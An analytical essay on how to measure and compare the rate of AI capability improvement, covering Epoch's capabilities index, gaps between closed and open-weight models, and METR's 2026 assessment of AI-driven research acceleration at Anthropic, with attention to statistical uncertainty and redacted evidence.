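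Epoch has also moved the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on the change by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, dated 4 November 2026. Epoch says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. For a rate of improvement, the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores matters more than the uncertainty in each score, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty moves both scores in the same direction and largely cancels out. A comparison of the pace before and after November 2026 should use the new method for both periods.

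## OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models: comparing developers' rates

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and summer 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The frontier has risen much more steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or roughly two points every seven weeks. That is less than the uncertainty in most scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

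In Epoch's table of 1 September 2026, 17 models set a new record, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5. Eight of them replaced a model from the same developer, as when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro, so the lead passed between developers only nine times.

A developer can also improve quickly while it is behind. According to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 gave Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the lead to OpenAI's o1-mini that September, and Anthropic trailed for the next 21 months. In that time, Anthropic's best score rose by 32 points and OpenAI's by 25.

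### From the first model to the latest

The simplest calculation of a developer's rate uses only its first and latest models. The latest scores here come from Epoch AI's 16 September 2026 edition, in which Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 and GPT-6 Astra scores 166. The older scores come from the 1 September edition.

| Developer | First model | Latest model | Gain | Years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
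| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Fable 5.1 (164) | 37.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 39.8 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 (127.6) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 38.4 | 2.4 | 16.0 |

Anthropic's rate of improvement is higher than OpenAI's if OpenAI's record starts with GPT-4, but lower if it starts with GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months between those two models, so including that period lowers its rate.

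Both OpenAI figures are correct averages for their periods, but only the second covers about the same period as Anthropic's. To compare the developers since 2023, we also have to start Anthropic's record earlier, with Claude 2, from July 2023, which scores 119.5. Measured from there, Anthropic improved by 14.2 points a year. This is faster than OpenAI's rate over the longer period, although Anthropic started almost seven points lower.

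Mixing scores from two editions adds a small error. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 to 162 between them, though the model didn't change. If the two newest models also gained about a point this way, the rates since early 2024 are about 0.4 points a year too high for both developers.

### A line through every record

Fitting a straight line through all of a developer's records uses more of the evidence than calculating a rate from two models. A record is a model that scored higher than every earlier model from the same developer. The next table gives the slopes of these lines, in points a year, with their standard errors. All the scores come from the 1 September edition, so the two newest models are not included.

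| Records since | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 14.7 ± 0.7 | 16.3 ± 0.8 | 13.9 ± 0.6 |
| September 2024 | 15.4 ± 1.1 | 14.1 ± 0.8 | 12.8 ± 1.0 |

Even with lines, whether Anthropic or OpenAI improves faster depends on the starting date. In September 2024, o1-mini raised OpenAI's best score by 7.6 points, five weeks after the company's previous record. The slope in the first row includes that jump, but the slope in the second row doesn't, because its line starts at o1-mini.

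Neither difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is clear, given the standard errors. OpenAI's lead in the first row is 1.6 points a year with a standard error of 1.1, and Anthropic's lead in the second is 1.3 points a year with a standard error of 1.4. Each of these standard errors is the square root of the sum of the two companies' squared standard errors. The index supports, at most, the conclusion that the two companies have improved at about the same rate since 2024.

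The September models provide a small check on the lines from the second row. Extending those lines gives 162.8 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 165.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Their published scores were slightly higher, at 164 and 166, and the change of edition may account for most of the difference.

The open-weight column tracks the best model available at any given time from Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Their combined record could rise smoothly even if each company improved in occasional large steps. A fair comparison would use the record for the best closed model from any company, which rose 14 points a year.

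The fixed scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 don't favour either company, because they only set the size of a point.

The choice of benchmarks could change the order, however. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, while Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering with 167 to Astra's 164. Relative to their general scores, Claude models have long been stronger in software engineering and weaker in mathematics. Epoch found in May that this weakness may be shrinking. If so, Anthropic's models have recently improved faster in mathematics than on the general index.

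### How many releases it takes to see a change

The standard errors in the table come from this formula:

standard error of the slope = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)².

Here t is each model's release date in years, t̄ is the average date, and σ is the typical distance of the scores from the line. That distance was 1.7 points for Anthropic since early 2024 and 2.1 for OpenAI, so 2 points is a realistic value.

Suppose a developer has improved by 15 points a year for a long time, and its pace then doubles to 30. It releases three models over the next four months, at 0, 2 and 4 months. The dates are one sixth of a year from their average, or exactly on it, so

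standard error = 2 / √(2 × (1/6)²) = 8.5 points a year.

The increase of 15 points a year is less than twice this standard error, so it could be due to chance. Four releases over six months would reduce the error to 5.4, which is enough to strongly suspect a real increase. Six evenly spaced releases over a full year would reduce it to 2.4, less than a sixth of the increase. A smaller acceleration, from 15 to 20 points a year, would be hard to establish even after a year.

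Tracking a developer for longer improves the estimate of its rate more than having more releases does. If the releases are evenly spaced, doubling the period with the same number of releases halves the error, while doubling the number of releases within the same period reduces it by less than a third. Many small updates in one quarter therefore provide little evidence about a developer's pace.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that the scores' errors are unrelated, but two models built on the same base model probably share strengths that the benchmarks happen to reward. Using only records also favours models whose scores are too high by chance. A model that is better than its predecessor but scores low by chance is left out.

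The scores of the newest leading models are also less precise than those of the leading models of 2025. Epoch's 90% interval is 3.9 points wide for Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, probably because the newest models score near the maximum on many benchmarks. The lower precision makes a recent change of pace harder to detect.

For its own trend lines, Epoch recalculates the index on 500 random resamples of the benchmark results and fits a new line each time. The spread of the 500 slopes shows how uncertain the rate is. Outsiders could use the same method to compare two developers, taking the difference between their slopes in each resample so that shared errors largely cancel out.

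### Gaps in months

News reports more often give the gap between developers in months. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this gap as the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's current score. On one version of the Artificial Analysis index, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, which is generous because a model that is probably still behind can pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright,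 the gap grew to six months.

The stricter figure fits the rest of the data better. Epoch also found an average difference of 8 points on the index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's rate of 14 points a year.

A gap that stays constant means that both sides improve at the same rate, with a delay. If the frontier's pace doubled and the gap stayed at four months, the open-weight models' pace would double four months later. When the rates differ, the gap changes:

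change in the gap per month = 1 − follower's rate / frontier's rate.

At rates of 12.8 points a year for the follower and 14 for the leader, the gap grows by about one month a year. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average gap of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has grown. But a small error in the follower's rate would change this result considerably. If the rate were 13.8 points a year instead of 12.8, the gap would hardly grow.

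Measuring the gap between developers in months doesn't require an interval scale, and neither does measuring the time a developer takes to get from one level to another. The table shows when OpenAI, Anthropic and the best open-weight model first reached each of five levels on the index, with the number of days after OpenAI in brackets.

| Level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
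| 141 | o1, December 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (69) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (162) |
| 146 | o3, April 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (166) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (204) |
| 149 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (109) | GLM-5.1, April 2026 (243) |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 (56) | Kimi K3, July 2026 (217) |
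| 161 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (47) | – |

OpenAI took 492 days to get from 141 to 161 and Anthropic took 470, so their average pace was almost the same on this measure too. But Anthropic fell further behind in 2025, then went from 146 to 161 in 253 days, a gain that had taken OpenAI 372. The open-weight models were slower, taking 414 days to get from 141 to 154, compared with 359 for OpenAI and 346 for Anthropic.

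These times depend on the chosen levels, because a developer's best score rises in steps. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.97. If the third level were 150 instead of 149, Anthropic would reach it only with Claude Opus 4.6, and its lag behind OpenAI would grow from 109 days to 182.

Other tests give larger gaps than Epoch's average of four months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks and about seven months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture. On the programming test WeirdML, open-weight models needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. Under the stricter rule, the first open-weight model to score higher than GPT-4 on the ECI came out 16 months after it.

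Open-weight models may also look better on public benchmarks than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate how far open-weight models lag by almost a factor of two. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to tests they can see. The gap may also be wider on private benchmarks because testers often run these models through outside companies, some of which may serve them badly.

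Private tests don't always reflect users' needs better than public ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the market for AI models and found that hiding the questions brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few.

Tuning models to public tests exaggerates their rate of improvement only if the tuning has increased over time. The same is true of the bonus from private variants on Arena. Running old and new open-weight models on the same private test would show whether tuning has increased.

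### Release dates and models held back

All these rates use release dates, which depend on business decisions as well as on technical progress. Suppose a developer improves steadily by 15 points a year and finishes a model every three months. If it releases one model two months late and the next on time, its rate appears to fall to 9 points a year and then rise to 45.

Anthropic's record contains an even more extreme case. The company released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and, twelve days later, Claude Fable 5, which scored 4.8 points higher. That amounts to almost 145 points a year, which is not a meaningful measure of how fast Anthropic was improving. A line through many records is much less sensitive to such pairs.

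Frequent releases aren't a sign of fast progress, because a developer that split each release into two smaller ones would halve both the time between records and the gain from each without improving any faster. Since September 2024, OpenAI has beaten its own record every 65 days on average, with a typical gain of 2.8 points. Anthropic has done so every 66 days, with a typical gain of 3.1 points, and Google every 98 days, with a typical gain of 3.5.

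Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer always holds models back for the same number of months, its public models improve at the same rate as its internal ones. But a change in the delay distorts the measured rate. For example, if a developer that improves by 15 points a year goes from holding models back for three months to releasing them immediately, its public score jumps by almost 4 points. Anthropic's own version of the index avoids part of this problem by including unreleased models.

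The kind of model a developer releases can also change its apparent pace. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google's new models in Epoch's table were from its smaller and cheaper lines, such as Flash. From then until August, Google's best score rose at only 5 points a year. Its Flash models improved at 8 points a year between Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. So part of Google's apparent slowdown comes from the switch to smaller models, although its Flash models also improved more slowly than the frontier.

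### Spending more on each answer

OpenAI's records come from both ordinary and Pro versions of its models, but most since October 2025 have come from Pro versions, which use more computing power for each answer. OpenAI's score rose by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, but by only 12.2 points a year from GPT-5 to the ordinary GPT-5.5, which was released on the same day as the Pro version.

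Anthropic looks faster when the comparison follows one line of products from each developer. Its Opus models gained 17.7 points a year between August 2025 and July 2026, compared with 12.0 for OpenAI's ordinary flagship models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. But each rate is based on only two scores. With a scatter of 2 points, the difference of 5.7 points a year has a standard error of about 4. The products' use of computing power may also have changed, even where the name stayed the same.

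A more direct solution is to compare models at the same cost per task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A ranking by score alone doesn't show this difference.

Costs matter just as much when measuring one developer's progress. At maximum effort, Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on that index but cost about 60% more per task. Astra's results at different effort settings give a rough estimate of how much extra spending raises the score. On a later version of the index, Astra scored 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum effort, which cost 4.4 times as much. That is an average of 6.5 points for each doubling of the cost. At that rate, spending 60% more would add about 4 points.

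The real effect at the top of the range is probably smaller. Astra already scored 55 at high effort, so the last increases in spending added only 2 points. Sol also ran at its maximum setting and might not have improved with a larger budget. To separate the effect of better models from that of bigger budgets, Artificial Analysis would have to compare Astra and Sol at effort settings that cost the same.

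The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Fable 5 led Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, with 53.3%, but was the most expensive model to test, at around $2,174 for a full run. In about 8% of the tasks on the Artificial Analysis index, a safety filter passed the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the published score partly reflects the older model's performance.

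A fixed budget set in money depends on prices, which include the developer's profit and can change overnight, while one set in computing power is hard to check from outside. A low budget also misses abilities that appear only when a model works for a long time, which matters to people worried about what the most capable systems could do. Organisers can avoid choosing a single budget by publishing each model's score at several. Customers can then calculate the rate of improvement at a price they can afford, and safety researchers can calculate it at the highest budget tested.

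*The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report from Epoch AI, fixes the score and measures how quickly the cost of reaching it falls. This shows progress that a chart of the frontier leaves out. If a company's new model only matches its previous one, but at a tenth of the cost, the company's rate of improvement on the ECI is zero.

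## Anthropic in 2026: testing whether one developer has sped up

On Epoch's index, Anthropic and OpenAI have improved at about the same rate since 2024. The index is less suited to showing whether Anthropic has sped up in recent months, because Epoch tests models that outsiders can use, and Anthropic may already have newer ones in-house. Anthropic therefore calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes unreleased models. In November 2026, METR used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

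### The slope ratio

Like Epoch's index, the AECI turns a table of benchmark scores into one number per model. Anthropic adds scores on internal benchmarks, which gives it more evidence about its newest models than Epoch has. But outsiders can't run those benchmarks, so they can't repeat the calculation.

AECI values for models from early 2026 lie in the 150s and 160s, much like Epoch's, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The indexes use different benchmarks, and their makers set the scales separately.

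To measure acceleration, Anthropic and METR use the slope ratio:

slope ratio = points a year after the break / points a year before it.

The ratio of two rates is the same in any unit, so people can compare slope ratios from the two indexes even though they can't compare the scores. The comparison is valid only if a point means the same improvement everywhere on each index's scale, and each ratio depends on where the analyst puts the break.

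The first estimates from 2026 depend heavily on where the break is placed. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic's slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The slope of 67.4 covers only two months and depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score. An error of 2 points in that score would change the slope by 12 points a year and the ratio by nearly 0.8.

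Claude Opus 4.7 gave more reason to doubt that the higher figure reflected a lasting change. Anthropic fitted a line through eight models up to Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above, or about five months ahead of the trend. The slope ratio does not reflect Opus 4.7's closeness to the old trend, because the calculation uses only models that set a new record, and Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

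The line had a slope of 13.6 points a year, whereas Anthropic had previously estimated the slope up to Opus 4.6 at 15.7. If the later slope stayed the same, this lower estimate would raise the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one by 15%.

Estimates from the autumn covered a longer period. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites 1.7 times from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

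### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR could see benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute (the computing power used to train them), staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

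Using the AECI, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The broader range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval only describes how far chance could move the result of one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed the analysis, for example by making different choices about the data. All of these results are above 1, but 1.1 would hardly be an acceleration. Two-piece fits also produced many false alarms in simulations by Ho and colleagues, so a ratio above 1 is weaker evidence of acceleration than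 it looks.

METR's estimate is still much more reliable than the ratios from April, because the later slope now covers a year and several more models. If the last score were off by 2 points, a slope between two models a year apart would change by only 2 points a year, and the ratio by about 0.13.

### What the unreleased models add

METR's data included three recent models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. METR said its estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models.

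Adding unreleased models can raise the ratio even if the pace hasn't changed, as can a shorter delay before release. Suppose Anthropic used to gain 15 points a year and now gains 25.5, so the true ratio is 1.7. If the series records old models at their release and new ones as soon as they exist, a head start of about six weeks adds 3 points. Over one year, that is enough to raise the measured ratio to 1.9. The small difference between the two estimates is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic sped up further in the autumn.

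The same effect can't explain the whole acceleration. If Anthropic had kept improving by 15 points a year, its unreleased models would have to be almost 11 months ahead of its public ones to produce a ratio of 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates on METR's chart, a lead of about three weeks at the recent pace.

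As thezvi points out, anyone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data quite well.

One year of data can fit several explanations, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the earlier pace was 15 points a year, Anthropic gained 28.5 points between October 2025 and October 2026, and any jump came halfway through that year.

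| Account | Pace before the jump | Size of jump | Pace after the jump | Gain in the year | Expected gain next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pace throughout | 28.5 | 0 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Jump only | 15 | 13.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 15 |
| Jump, then a faster pace | 15 | 8.8 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 24.5 |

All three accounts imply the same gain for the year but very different gains for the next year. If the jump was the only change, Anthropic is already back to its old pace.

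The evidence is against a jump alone explaining the extra progress. In Anthropic's own calculation, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend, less than half of what a jump alone would require, so most of the extra progress must have come at another time. The unreleased models matter here because they provide scores from after the jump. dprkay agrees that METR's results rule out a jump alone. A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible.

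Epoch's scores provide a rough check that uses only released models and is outside Anthropic's control. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in early 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 146 in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in September 2026. Anthropic's scores therefore rose by at least 12.3 points a year in the earlier period and at most 19.5 in the later one, a ratio of no more than about 1.6. The calculation depends on three scores, each with an error of a few points. Like METR's results, it suggests that Anthropic sped up, but by a factor smaller than 1.9.

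### Observed acceleration and AI's share of it

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, a speed-up in progress meets the threshold only if it is a sustained doubling of the pace and AI caused it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration".

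A slope ratio of 2 doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold. More computing power, more staff or a good idea could also raise the pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 comes from AI, then

AI-attributable ratio = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

By this calculation, the observed ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI's contribution alone to be 2. METR's range extends from well below 2.25 to well above it.

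The answer also depends on what would have happened without AI. The calculation assumes that progress would otherwise have continued at least at its old pace, but research often gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If Anthropic's pace without AI would have fallen to 0.9 of its earlier value, AI multiplied it by 1.9 / 0.9, or about 2.1, which crosses the threshold. Nobody can observe what the pace would have been without AI, so we can't use data on the company's actual progress to choose between 1.7 and 2.1.

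This helps explain why people who read the same results disagree. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi. Anthropic's September statement may still have been correct at the time. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access and five tasks, and Anthropic described the findings of external testing as consistent with its own. METR's pre-release testing was much more limited than its eleven-week investigation of the company's internal data.

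The August risk report is harder to defend. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low but also called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

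A central estimate just below 2 means the chance of being above 2 is close to even. "Not yet" sounds much firmer than that, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

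### Computing power, staff reports and a guess of 80%

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in Anthropic's training compute does not by itself raise the slope ratio. If each tripling of compute adds the same number of points to the index, tripling it every year produces a straight line. The line gets steeper only if compute starts to grow faster.

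Doubling Anthropic's pace of progress through training compute alone would require a very large change in how fast that compute grows. If compute had been tripling every year and had produced all of Anthropic's progress, it would have to grow ninefold a year to double the pace. If it had produced only half of the progress, it would have to grow 27-fold a year, because it would need to contribute three times as much progress as before. METR had figures for training compute in each field of Anthropic's work, and a change that large would be hard to miss in them.

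METR's case for AI as the main cause is less direct. Its staff initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. If the pace nearly doubled anyway, some other input must have grown a lot, as Anthropic's use of AI in research had. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace.

An argument by elimination can fail if it overlooks a possible cause. It helps that METR could look at staff numbers and at who had contributed to which advances, but a new training method might not show up as an increase in any input. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. It calls the 80% a guess with substantial uncertainty.

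That history is also hard to reconcile with a line with a single bend. If AI's contribution kept growing, the pace should have kept rising after October 2025, unless the other causes faded at about the same rate. Such a line can only give the average pace since then, so the current pace could be more than 1.9 times the old one. A year of scores is too little data to tell.

The staff surveys contain the most striking numbers but are the weakest evidence. The Indian Express reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Many of the answers came from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Infobae, METR considered the surveys very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for individuals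 is not the same as a gain for the company.

Even if the answers were accurate, the company would speed up far less than its staff. Suppose half of the time it takes to improve a model goes into work that people can do 12 times as fast with AI, while the other half goes into waiting for experiments to finish. The overall speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) = 1.85.

If the productivity gain is 6-fold instead of 12-fold, the speed-up is 1.71. Doubling the self-reported gain raises the company's pace by only 8%. Reports of 6-fold and 12-fold gains are therefore both compatible with METR's estimate, but so are many other numbers, depending on how much of the work AI can speed up.

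In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR found an earlier staff survey unconvincing, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

A test that randomly assigned similar research tasks to be done with or without AI, and recorded how long each took, would measure AI's effect on those tasks better than a poll does. It would still leave out the waiting and the decisions about what to work on.

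### Too high or too low?

The AECI mostly measures tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The same doubt applies to Epoch's index and, as Naam's comparison with real research tasks suggests, to METR's time horizons.

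The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster than it was. METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. For the earlier slope alone to account for the difference, it would have to be about 20 points a year instead of 15.

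Epoch's scores support the idea of a slow period. In 2025 Anthropic took 217 days to get from 141 to 146 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI had taken 120. Anthropic then covered the next 15 points faster than OpenAI, whose pace was about 15 points a year in both stretches. So Anthropic did speed up relative to OpenAI, but part of the change may be a recovery from the slow period. Gains from catching up tend to end once a company has caught up, so a speed-up ratio that includes them is a doubtful basis for a forecast.

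METR also gives reasons why its figure may be too low. In its list of limitations, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it mentions signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and the possibility that further automation of research will speed up progress more. It also found that AECI growth had sometimes understated the growth of models' real-world effects.

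These reasons do not simply cancel out. An unusually slow baseline makes the measured ratio too high whatever happens next, while more automation would raise the future pace without making the estimate for the past year wrong. For that year, the reasons to expect a lower figure seem somewhat stronger, since the estimate from all developers is 1.4 and the one from Epoch's scores is at most 1.6.

The forecasts drawn from the report are even less certain. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or methods that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. According to Anthropic's staff, most of the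 speed-up came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, so extrapolating the current trend to full recursive self-improvement assumes a change in how the research is done.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose any removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

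Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers that worry METR.

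This is a reasonable argument for hiding descriptions of training methods, but a weaker one for hiding how much each cause contributed, though competitors could use even that to decide where to invest. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much the stated reason mattered and how much the commercial one did.

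The redactions weaken the case for attributing the pace to AI more than they weaken the measurement of the pace itself. METR published its chart of AECI scores, so readers such as dprkay could try other trend lines and see how the result changed. Outsiders can't do the same for the 80% figure. thezvi takes METR's wording to imply that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. METR's judgment deserves some extra trust because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

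Critics want more people to see the full report. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should obtain it and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Less drastically, Anthropic could let a second evaluator repeat the analysis without seeing METR's conclusion. Comparing the two estimates of AI's share would show how much the result depends on one team's judgment, without revealing anything more to competitors.

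OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI handles their staff's real research tasks. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. Such data can show which work AI does well, but showing whether a company's models are improving faster requires scores that go back to before the change. METR's assessment has those scores for Anthropic. A similar assessment of OpenAI and Google would help to show whether the whole field has sped up or only one company.

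McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including its position relative to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could make the pace easy to check without revealing its methods by publishing each model's score and date, which are enough to calculate a slope ratio. The scores could be on an arbitrary scale, because the ratio doesn't depend on the unit. Anthropic would also need to date all its models from 2024 onward, released or not, by the same rule, such as the day training ended.
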